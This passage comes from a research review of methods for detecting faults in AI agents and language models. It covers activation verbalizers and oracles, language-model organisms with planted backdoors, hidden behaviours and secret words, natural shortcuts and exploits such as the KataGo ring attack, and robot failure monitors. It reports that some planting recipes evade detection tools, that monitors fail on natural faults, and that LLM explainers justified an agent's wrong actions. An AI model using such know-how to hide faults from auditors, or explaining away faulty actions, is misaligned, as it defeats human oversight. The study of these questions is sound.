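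These audits measured diagnosis more than detection. The auditor's task was to find the cause of the model's misalignment, so it already knew the model had a fault. A test on one faulty model also can't give a false-alarm rate. The verbalizer began as a copy of the faulty model, so it had learned from the same invented documents, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their training drew out this hidden knowledge. A chess engine or a maze-running policy can't write, so a verbalizer couldn't begin as a copy of it, and a language model reading its activations would have to learn from scratch what they mean.

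### Readers that invent content

A verbalizer's description of another model's activations can include knowledge that came from the verbalizer itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with planted facts in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They trained a target model on biographies of invented people, including each person's country and favourite food, and then used two verbalization methods to try to recover these facts from the target's activations. When the names and attributes were all fictional, both methods scored 0% on all six attributes, even though the target had learned them.

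The researchers then reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer knew the invented people and the target did not. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge should have found nothing, but a method trained to answer questions about activations gave the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. It averaged 27%, slightly above its 24% when the target did know the people. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but the scores give little sign that the method was reading the target's knowledge.

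In another test, Li and colleagues used questions about ordinary facts, such as a country's currency. A Llama model that saw only the original text answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as the verbalizer that read Llama's activations. When they trained a model from a different family, Ministral, to read Llama's activations, accuracy on the six kinds of fact, which had ranged from 41% to 84%, fell to between 0% and 20%. Ministral's low accuracy in reading another language model's activations is a reason not to assume that an adapter for a control policy will work.

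Natural language autoencoders also invent details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four released autoencoders by having a language model split each description into claims and compare them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up 55% to 75% of the words. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

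The descriptions were still informative enough that another language model, given only a description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Lek and colleagues' measure also has a drawback for finding faults. It would count a correct report of a hidden goal as unsupported, because the source text doesn't mention the goal.

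When Lek and colleagues trained three models, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. An alternative reward, based on the whole range of activations that fit a description, lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% in one model and by about 10 percentage points in the other two. Even the lowest of these rates would give an auditor many false leads.

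### Questions, confidence and missed concepts

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer specific questions about another model's activations. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word through fine-tuning but never wrote it. The oracles' answers come with no measure of confidence, so they compared five ways of estimating it. The best method was to list the possible words and have the oracle score each one, which also made its answers more accurate. This method suits a planted fault because the tester can put the right answer on the list, which a buyer with an unfamiliar agent may not be able to do.

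An oracle's failure to report a fault is weak evidence that the fault is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how fine-tuned oracles can fail to report a particular concept even when the activations contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern that a backdoored model may be unable to describe its trigger even if other methods can detect it.

Reading activations also needs to outperform simpler methods. In an informal check reported in *Activation Oracles* (2025), an oracle identified two of three factual errors in a model's answer, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a larger comparison on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five tests of behaviour such as flattery, lying and reward hacking. The average ROC-AUC was 0.796 for an activation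 oracle and 0.828 for an outside model that read only the transcript.

The best method, which scored 0.907, trained the Qwen model itself to answer questions about its behaviour in a separate role. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that access to the model's own computation helped. This method can't be used with a policy that doesn't use language.

### Explaining an active-inference agent

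Some explainers receive a written summary of an agent's state instead of its activations. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this arrangement on an active inference agent that adjusts electricity generation to German demand. Such an agent keeps an explicit estimate of the state of the world and chooses actions that should keep the estimate accurate and make preferred outcomes likely. At each step, one of three language models received the agent's previous and current estimates, the latest demand reading, a forecast, the gap between supply and demand, and the action. The model then had to explain the action in one sentence.

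Raval and colleagues called an action wrong if it moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand and the agent's own planner rated an action in the other direction as better. For example, cutting generation just before demand rose was wrong if the planner rated an increase as better. A wrong action in this sense need not be harmful, since the largest action is 5 megawatts on a grid of about 50,000. The definition is also hard to reconcile with their description of the agent, which is supposed to choose the action its planner rates best.

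GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19 of 20. The samples are too small to rank the three models. The models cited correct numbers but presented the action as cautious or as following the forecast. More detailed access to the agent might not have helped, because the models failed to judge the information they already had.

The researchers acknowledge several serious limits. They asked the explainers why the agent chose the action, which implies that the agent had a good reason, and told them to ignore the mathematics. They never tried neutral wording. The cases came from about eight days of data, and the logs don't record how the researchers selected them. The researchers wrote down the exact definition of a wrong action only after the experiment, and can't show that every case meets it. They ran no matching test on correct actions,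 so the results don't show whether the explainers were more critical of wrong actions than of right ones.

Raval and colleagues also planted a fault in the agent's input by adding 600 megawatts to ten consecutive demand readings. This moved the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, but none of the 30 explanations flagged a problem. The agent's normal error was already about 403 megawatts, so the change may have been too small for any monitor to detect. They didn't run a simple statistical alarm for comparison.

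### A comparison that would isolate the interface

The test proposed earlier for maze-running mice, in which a monitor sees only mazes with the cheese in the corner, could also show whether an adapter helps. If the test used 50 mice that seek the cheese and 50 that seek the corner, each mouse would probably need its own adapter, because separate training runs can arrange activations differently. S I and colleagues retrained their projector for every new engine, and reported that the projector and its first training stage added only one or two GPU-hours for the largest model.

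The adapters would also train only with the cheese in the corner, so that the right answers to the training questions would not reveal the fault. Those questions might be about which square the mouse will enter next or where it will be in five steps. The language model would also need practice at answering questions about goals. It could practise on other agents that seek keys or coloured shapes, but never on a corner-seeking mouse. In the test, it would have to predict where each mouse would go if the cheese were elsewhere.

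The tester would compare three versions of the reader, all with the same language model, questions and amount of training:

- The first sees only a written record of the maze and the mouse's moves.
- The second also receives state tokens from that mouse.
- The third receives state tokens from a cheese-seeking mouse in the same maze, whichever mouse it is judging.

If the second version does no better than the first, the adapter adds nothing useful. If it does no better than the third, its tokens probably describe the maze rather than the mouse's goal. Comparing it with an ordinary probe trained on the same activations would show whether the language model is needed.

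The wording of the questions also affects the reader's answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an activation oracle a two-way question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because a model may favour the option it read last. For the mice, the tester could ask "cheese or corner?" and then "corner or cheese?". If the reader's preference for "corner" is 1.2 when that option comes last and −0.4 when it comes first, the mouse's score is the average, 0.4. An open question, such as "What is the mouse trying to reach?", would be a harder test because it doesn't suggest the fault to the reader.

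With 50 mice of each kind, a ROC-AUC of 0.80 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.09. But all three readers would judge the same mice, so the tester could estimate the differences between the readers more precisely if they tended to misjudge the same ones.

The same design would work for backdoors in Colorful Memory, where the agent passes the trigger long before it chooses an object. The adapters would train on episodes without the trigger, and the reader would have to predict the agent's choice while the agent was still in the corridor. The behaviour-only reader would need to see the wall colours, since the agent sees them. If state tokens helped only after the adapter had trained on the same backdoor, the reader would be recognising a known fault, as TrojAI's detectors did, and we would have no added reason to trust its answers to open questions.

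## Faults that arose without being planted

Ordinary training also produces faults that nobody planted. A buyer worried about accidents rather than sabotage needs a monitor that finds these faults. Researchers have documented a few in game-playing agents and robots, and many more in image classifiers. Some behave much like a backdoor or a proxy goal, while others resemble neither.

### Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle

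In the Atari game Pong, two players use paddles to bat a ball back and forth. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, slightly late, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from that paddle alone. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. Because the ball flickers on the screen, the paddle may even be the more reliable guide.

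By building agents whose decisions people can follow, they discovered that agents use this shortcut. The first part of such an agent lists the objects on the screen and properties such as their position and colour. In these experiments, it read this information from the game's memory. The second part computes relations between objects, such as distance. The third chooses an action, using a small neural network that the researchers then converted into a decision tree. Every decision must pass through these named quantities, which form a "concept bottleneck", so a person can see which ones the agent used.

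In Pong, the tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The scores would not have revealed this, because these agents won by 17.2 points on average, compared with 16.4 for ordinary deep networks and 14.6 for a human player.

The deep networks had the same fault. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, both kinds of agent did no better than a random policy. Part of that drop could come from the unfamiliar picture, since the paddle had always been on the screen in training. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the paddle stays visible but stops moving after each return. They cite the results from both versions as evidence against importance maps, a popular way of inspecting such networks by highlighting the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. The maps had marked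 both paddles and the ball, so an examiner could easily have concluded that the agent was aiming the ball past its opponent. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they didn't show what the network used it for.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents won by 17.5 points and could also play against an invisible opponent.

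This fault resembles the proxy goals of the purpose-built mazes, because the shortcut and the intended strategy earned about the same reward in training. But an agent that plays at random level isn't competently pursuing another goal, so this one is better described as doing the right task from the wrong cue. The agent uses the shortcut at every step, so it has no dormant behaviour for a monitor to catch, and a run-time monitor calibrated on ordinary games would learn to treat the shortcut as normal. Such a monitor might well raise an alarm when the opponent vanished, but it would probably do the same for a sound agent.

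Wrong rewards also arise by accident. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents stayed there punching and didn't finish the level until the researchers added a bonus for progress towards the joey. In Skiing, the researchers first tried to correct the reward by basing it on the agent's position relative to a pair of flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed solved the problem. A tester could spot both of these faults by watching the agent play, but not the Pong shortcut.

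### The same flaw in a very small network

A year later, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found the Pong shortcut in a network's connections. Their method gives each neuron a position on a flat diagram, with the layers one unit apart, and penalises long connections during training. A connection of weight w and length d adds a penalty proportional to

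log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

For a weight of 1, the shortest possible connection (d = 1) has a penalty of 0.05 and the longest (d = 1.41) has a penalty of 0.38. Training therefore removes most connections, and the program periodically moves important neurons closer to the neurons they connect to. It then deletes the weakest remaining connections.

Soligo and colleagues trained a Pong agent that received six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions. A normal network had 435 parameters, but their method produced one with 37 that still won every game. A person can trace which inputs reach the output in a network this small, and the height of the opponent's paddle remained strongly connected. When they retrained without that input, they could still get agents that won every game.

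The researchers knew about the flaw from Delfosse and colleagues' work, so this was not a blind discovery. The diagram alone can't show that the connection is a fault. A good player might watch the opponent to aim past it, and only someone who knows how the built-in opponent moves would be suspicious. The method has to shape the network during training, so a buyer couldn't apply it to a finished agent.

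### A blind spot in Go programs

KataGo, a leading Go program and a much stronger agent, has a weakness that looks more like a backdoor. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against the program at superhuman settings. The opponent plays poor Go by normal standards. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The same strategy works on other strong Go programs, and skilled people can use it without a computer's help.

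The ring of stones acts as a trigger. It is in-distribution, since the rules allow it, but it rarely occurs in normal play, and the program plays extremely well without it. Unlike with a planted backdoor, no training reward ever favoured the bad moves. The program seems never to have learned to judge such groups correctly, so there may be no second, hidden policy for a monitor to find.

The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

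### Natural trojans in TrojAI's clean models

Weaknesses like this could distort a testbed's scores, because finding one in a clean model counts as a false alarm. Reese and colleagues investigated whether this had happened in TrojAI. They sometimes call such weaknesses natural trojans, but more often natural vulnerabilities, because "trojan" implies intent to harm. Their evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, with some from text models and none from reinforcement-learning agents.

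The first step was to select clean models that detectors often misclassified. A clean model became a candidate if at least half of the teams' best detectors labeled it backdoored. Over the first 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (7%) were candidates, and in most rounds the share was between 4% and 14%.

These figures measure how often detectors raised the same false alarm, not how often clean models contain a vulnerability. To look for a cause, the researchers compared the candidates' training settings with those of randomly chosen sets of clean models. Candidates tended to have had more adversarial training, in which a model is trained on deliberately altered inputs. In one text round, half of them had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings did not trigger false alarms.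 The false alarms may have arisen because the detectors had not been developed to handle models of that sort.

In a second study, Reese and colleagues directly searched one round's traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that would make them misread signs. In the backdoored models, the search sometimes found the planted trigger. With those cases excluded, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. But no remaining patch of the same size and position as a planted trigger worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted ones, and that they did not seem to be distorting the competition's scores.

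The first conclusion is better supported than the second. That round had only one candidate among its 108 clean models, so there were almost no shared false alarms to explain. A round with many candidates would have been a better test for a link.

The third study measured shortcuts in a classifier of satellite images, which identified about 60 kinds of place with 67% accuracy. The researchers asked whether an irrelevant condition, such as the time of day, changed the error rate for one kind of place. If the error rates are p in n images with the condition and p′ in n′ images without it, and p* is the rate in all of them together, the score is

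z = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

Suppose the model misclassifies 60 of 200 military sites photographed in the early morning and 400 of 800 photographed at other times. Then p = 0.3, p′ = 0.5 and p* = 0.46, so z is about −5, which is much further from zero than chance would normally produce. The actual score for military sites photographed between 8 and 9 o'clock was −14.3. The researchers had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which inflates the score, though hardly enough to explain a value that large.

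A high score does not show that the time of day acts as a trigger. The calculation assumes that the time of day is unrelated to other differences, but the satellite may, for example, have photographed different countries at different hours. Even if time is the cause, it changes the error rate without making the model give one chosen answer, as a trigger would. Reese and colleagues proposed checking whether models with high scores also attract more false alarms, but left this for future work. TrojAI therefore never established whether detectors of planted trojans also flag natural ones.

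### Scanners for planted backdoors on normal models

An earlier study ran such detectors on normal models, though again not on agents. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 models not known to have been poisoned, mostly image classifiers and some text models. They searched these models for natural equivalents of 20 kinds of planted backdoor. An equivalent counted only if a single rule for altering the input pushed most examples towards one wrong answer without changing what a person would see in them.

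They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 94% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong class. A planted patch they show for comparison covered 4.6%. In a text model that judges film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" caused 90% of positive reviews to be classified as negative.

Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones, or 21%. They missed some because many scanners look for a fixed patch and can hardly find a trigger whose shape and position change with each image, whether or not it was planted. The figure also depends on Tao and colleagues' own search, which produced the 315. A fairer measure would compare a scanner's success on planted and natural triggers of the same form and size.

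Tao and colleagues' natural triggers were as strong as many planted ones, while TrojAI's were weaker. The two teams studied different models, and TrojAI's had been trained to resist perturbed inputs. TrojAI's researchers also wanted patches that closely matched their own planted triggers, whereas Tao and colleagues allowed many more kinds of change. How common natural backdoors are therefore depends a good deal on which changes researchers allow.

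Guo and colleagues trained opponents to provoke hidden failures in agents playing two-player games, and never found a trigger in a clean agent. However, their method looks only for faults in which the agent keeps failing after its opponent has stopped attacking. It would probably miss a weakness that the opponent has to keep exploiting, like the one in Go. The result suggests that clean agents in these games seldom collapse after a few odd moves, but they may have other weaknesses.

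### Rewarding an agent for hiding bad behaviour

TrojAI's test team also tried to bring about a more worrying fault, the treacherous turn, without planting it. Bostrom's example is a paperclip-making machine that cooperates until people can no longer switch it off and then turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

In the team's simple environments, a signal or a second agent served as the observer. No agent learned the behaviour from the reward alone, though the team could easily plant it.

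A treacherous turn can be harder to learn than the behaviour in the gridworld in which agents took a forbidden shortcut only when their supervisor was away. There, the penalty depended only on whether the supervisor was present, which the agent could see, so it could learn the two cases separately. A treacherous turn requires a long stretch of good behaviour followed by a change at the right moment. An agent that explores more or less at random may never try that sequence, and training can't reinforce it unless the agent does.

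The team doesn't report how many environments or training runs it tried, so its failure to find a natural example is weak evidence about how often such behaviour might arise elsewhere, especially in agents that can plan. It does mean that a testbed containing this fault would have to rely on planted examples, with no natural ones for comparison.

### Robots that fail when the view changes

Robot policies provide more natural failures, because a small change to the scene often causes one. Researchers choose the change but not the weakness it exposes. Many of these policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, so they only partly represent the agents discussed so far.

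*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 attempts at five tasks, but 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

The researchers recorded activations at every step and trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed attempts, the probe distinguished the last 15 steps before failure from the others with a ROC-AUC of 0.972. A behavioural monitor, which measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image, scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The probe's precision was much weaker because few steps come just before a failure, averaging 0.352 over all detection rates.

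The score of 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would do on new attempts. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on separate runs of the same tasks, with the same starting positions and random seed. The probe could have been detecting a familiar attempt, or how far along the attempt was, since some failures were counted as occurring when time ran out. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe scored 0.689. Changing the colours caused no failures in 100 attempts, so it could not test the probe.

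False alarms were a problem even on unaltered images. When the alarm was set to go off at the top 5% of scores from those runs, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt, so a supervisor who stopped the robot at every warning would interrupt a typical attempt about three times. Some of these warnings may have been correct, because the robot failed 43 of its 100 ordinary attempts.

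### Naming what changed before a failure

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a policy's activations into separate features. They gave a feature a name, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next", only if that description was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active. The name also had to hold up on attempts that were not used to choose it.

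To check that the policy used these features, the researchers held one at a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the named direction on at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion features, compared with at most 25% before. In another policy, π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. A feature's name can therefore be an accurate description but still mislead someone who wants to steer the robot with it.

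The monitor tracks which named features are active, how long they stay active and how often they switch on and off. It learns from labelled successes and failures, as TrojAI's detectors learned from labelled agents. The table compares its ROC-AUC scores on attempts left out of training with those of a monitor that uses all the activations. The figures in brackets show the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm.

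| Policy and task | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
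| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

On the simulated π0.5 tasks, where the researchers had moved and turned objects until 30% of attempts failed, the difference between 0.991 and 0.988 is too small to matter. However, the monitor using named features gave half as many false alarms and raised the alarm a median of 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the monitor using all the activations. Both monitors usually detected failures in progress rather than predicting them. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones, but it was much slower. They did not compare their monitor with one that watches the robot's movements, so the results don't show that reading activations was necessary.

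On the real robot, the uncertainty ranges for both monitors in the table included chance performance. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left the monitors little failing behavior to detect. A variant the researchers had chosen in advance did better on the stove task, catching 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

The named features were also meant to explain failures. If the feature for closing the gripper becomes active while the one for being near the bowl stays off, the monitor can report that the policy selected the closing action too early. A language model turned records of these features into short notes, but the notes identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A fixed rule applied to the same records did about as well, so the notes were probably limited mainly by what the named features covered rather than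 by how the language model described them.

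## Experiments on whether the way a fault is planted changes what monitors find

Most of the direct experiments on this question use language models. Researchers train a finished model further until it has some odd or harmful habit, and call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Several teams have planted the same habit by different methods and compared how well the same tools detect it.

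Results from language-model organisms may not carry over to small game-playing policies. A language-model organism usually starts as a finished model, so researchers can compare its activations with the original's. Most LavaWorld agents with a backdoor learned to enter lava while they were learning to reach the goal, so they have no earlier clean version. Many of the tools also turn activations into words, but a policy with three actions has no vocabulary. And a LavaWorld agent spends a fifth of its training on the backdoor, while a planted habit is a tiny part of what a language model has learned. The backdoor might leave a stronger trace in the small network, or one that is harder to separate from its other skills.

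### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it is narrow if all the new data concern one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as articles recommending baking cakes at 450 degrees. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers.

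The researchers ran each organism and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations in the middle layer from the organism's and averaged the result over all the passages:

δ = average of (h_organism − h_original)

Suppose there are only two activations, and the differences on three passages are (0.5, 0.3), (0.6, −0.2) and (0.4, −0.1). The average is (0.5, 0). Averaging cancels out the differences that vary from passage to passage and leaves the shift that fine-tuning added everywhere.

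Minder and colleagues translated δ into words. Depending on the organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the fine-tuning. They also added a scaled-up δ to the activations while the organism answered ordinary requests. When they did this with the baking organism and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cake-baking methods.

A language model acting as an investigator received these clues and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an investigator with 50 prompts and no clues. The clues came from text unrelated to the planted habit, so this method can work while a fault is dormant. But it detects narrow training, which a natural fault may not involve. Minder and colleagues also examined models after broad training for conversation and found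 little or no trace of that training.

They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each organism's activations along δ with the original model's values. The organisms became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of the three models became better at predicting ordinary text.

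Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. One ordinary passage for every ten documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. However, the organisms also learned the false facts less well. In a small Llama model, the one-to-ten ratio eliminated the trace but also some of the false belief. The investigator's lower grades may therefore partly reflect a weaker fault.

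### One habit, seven recipes

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for the strength of the fault. They gave two models of about a billion parameters each three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often on 435 test prompts. The rates were roughly 30% for baking, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines, and most versions were within 6 percentage points of a reference version.

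The researchers used three training methods to plant the quirk. In the first, the model imitates responses that contain the quirk. In the second, it learns to predict synthetic documents that mention the quirk. In the third, direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to prefer a response with the quirk to a similar one without it. They applied each method to a finished model, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gave six recipes.

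The seventh recipe, called "integrated", adds the quirk examples to a model's original preference training, where they make up less than 2.5% of about 378,000 examples. This recipe comes closest to the way a natural fault might arise, because the quirk develops alongside everything else the model learns at that stage.

The researchers also used distillation, training each clean "student" model to imitate the responses of an organism with a different design. The table shows how often an investigator who did not know the quirk could identify it from the answers of an activation oracle, which read activations from prompts that did not call for the quirk.

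| Planting method | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over recipes | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated recipe only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, average over trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers that imitated responses | 28.9% |
| Distillation from document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Distillation from DPO teachers | 5.6% |

The same tool would therefore look fairly useful or nearly useless depending on how the tester planted the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training is easier to detect partly because the style of its data is unnatural. A student model is trained only on its teacher's responses, which express the quirk in the teacher's usual style.

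They also tried three other tools. Steering adds activation differences while the model writes, as in the earlier study. The logit lens converts activations directly into likely next words, and the Jacobian lens is a version that works better in early layers. The integrated recipe usually had the lowest or second-lowest score with the oracle and with steering. Otherwise, the ranking of the recipes changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

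Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect either. Across eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable reduction, but their organisms trained on mixed data had often learned the false facts less well. Matching quirk strength may have removed part of that effect, although the two studies also used different tools and training data.

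When the researchers replaced the submarine examples with newly generated ones, the quirk was as strong as before but generally harder to detect. Changing the order of the training data made little difference to detection, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the gaps between recipes. However, they tested reordering only on the baking quirk, where the tools' scores were already low and had little room to fall.

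The recipes differ in dataset size and starting model as well as training method. To plant the submarine quirk in one of the models, ordinary DPO without mixing used 368 examples, while the integrated recipe used about 385,000. The integrated recipe also started from a model that had not yet had preference training. Subtracting that model's activations from the finished model's gives a difference that includes everything preference training changed, which probably makes the quirk harder to pick out. The same difficulty would arise with a natural fault.

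*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also found that the training method affects detection. Its 56 organisms cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and don't admit to the behaviour when asked. Auditors had more success with organisms trained on synthetic documents than with those trained on demonstrations. But Szablewski and colleagues point out that *AuditBench* does not match the strength of the behaviour across training methods, so some organisms may be easier to audit because their behaviour is more obvious.

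### How natural an organism is

Planting a fault can also damage a model in other ways. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured this damage and examined whether it affects the tools. Their measure of activation naturalness uses the same average difference, δ, from 10,000 passages of web text. They translate δ into 20 words at each of five positions, and a language model judges how many of the 100 words relate to the planted behaviour. An organism scores 1 if none do and about 0.75 if 25 do. Other measures cover general knowledge, the quality of conversation, and whether a judge can distinguish the organism's written reasoning from the original's.

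The document-trained baking organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* scored 0.75 to 0.78 for activation naturalness. Wang and colleagues then planted medical biases, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without any mixing, every recipe scored at least 0.989, so narrow fine-tuning does not always leave a readable trace. This is possibly because the medical organisms learned only which answer to choose, and their training also rewarded the original answer in cases without the triggering feature.

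The researchers compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the desired answers, and tried each with and without an equal amount of ordinary chat data. DPO preserved more medical accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 matches the original model. There was no activation trace for the chat data to remove. Adding it made the organisms' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16, because the organisms picked up features of the chat data's style, such as bullet lists.

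The best results came from merging, which averages the weights of the organism and its original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_organism

At q = 0.8, one organism with an age bias still gave the biased answer in about three quarters of the relevant cases, while its medical accuracy and reasoning moved closer to the original's. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak for the researchers to count it as planted. A tester could try the same method on a policy that began as a clean agent, but nobody appears to have checked whether doing so makes a backdoor more realistic.

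To see whether this damage affects detection, Wang and colleagues returned to organisms from an earlier benchmark, *Pando* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Each organism follows a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car with certain features. An auditor sees ten of the organism's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and must predict its decisions in new cases.

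The original organisms, trained by imitation, scored 86% as high as the base model on conversation and 47% as high on natural reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO, which recovered much of the lost performance. The logit lens tended to improve most on the organisms that had regained the most knowledge and conversational ability. Across 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge.

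Careless planting can make a fault easier to find by leaving a trace that reveals it, or harder to find by damaging the model so that a tool works less well. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on *Pando* are informative because its simple setting favours the tools, so a tool that fails there is unlikely to succeed on real models. But a tool could also fail because planting the fault damaged the model, and it might do better on an undamaged one.

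The medical organisms show no simple relationship either. Wang and colleagues had a language model audit 163 of them. Among organisms with the race bias, those with higher medical accuracy revealed more about the bias through the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the gender bias, organisms that were better at conversation revealed less (−0.40). The organisms also differ in their training, so these correlations don't establish what caused the differences.

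### Probes that recognise the situation

A monitor that works while a model is running also has to predict what the model is about to do. Testers usually collect examples of good and bad behaviour from different situations, so a probe can score well just by recognising the situation.

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters the start of an unsafe response and read its activations at the last token, before it continued the text. Probes could identify the subject area of the prompt with a ROC-AUC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting whether the model would go on to behave unsafely scored 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always predicting the more common outcome.

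The behaviour probes also transferred poorly between subject areas. In five of six tests, training a probe on one area gave no benefit in another. Testing in only one area would not have revealed this.

In a second experiment, Fomin and colleagues found a direction in the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original (ROC-AUC 1.000). When they used it as an alarm, it did not go off in any of 143 contexts just before the model was due to respond, or in any of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response. A lower threshold might have caught some of these cases, but a direction that perfectly identifies the faulty model may still fail to detect when the fault is active.

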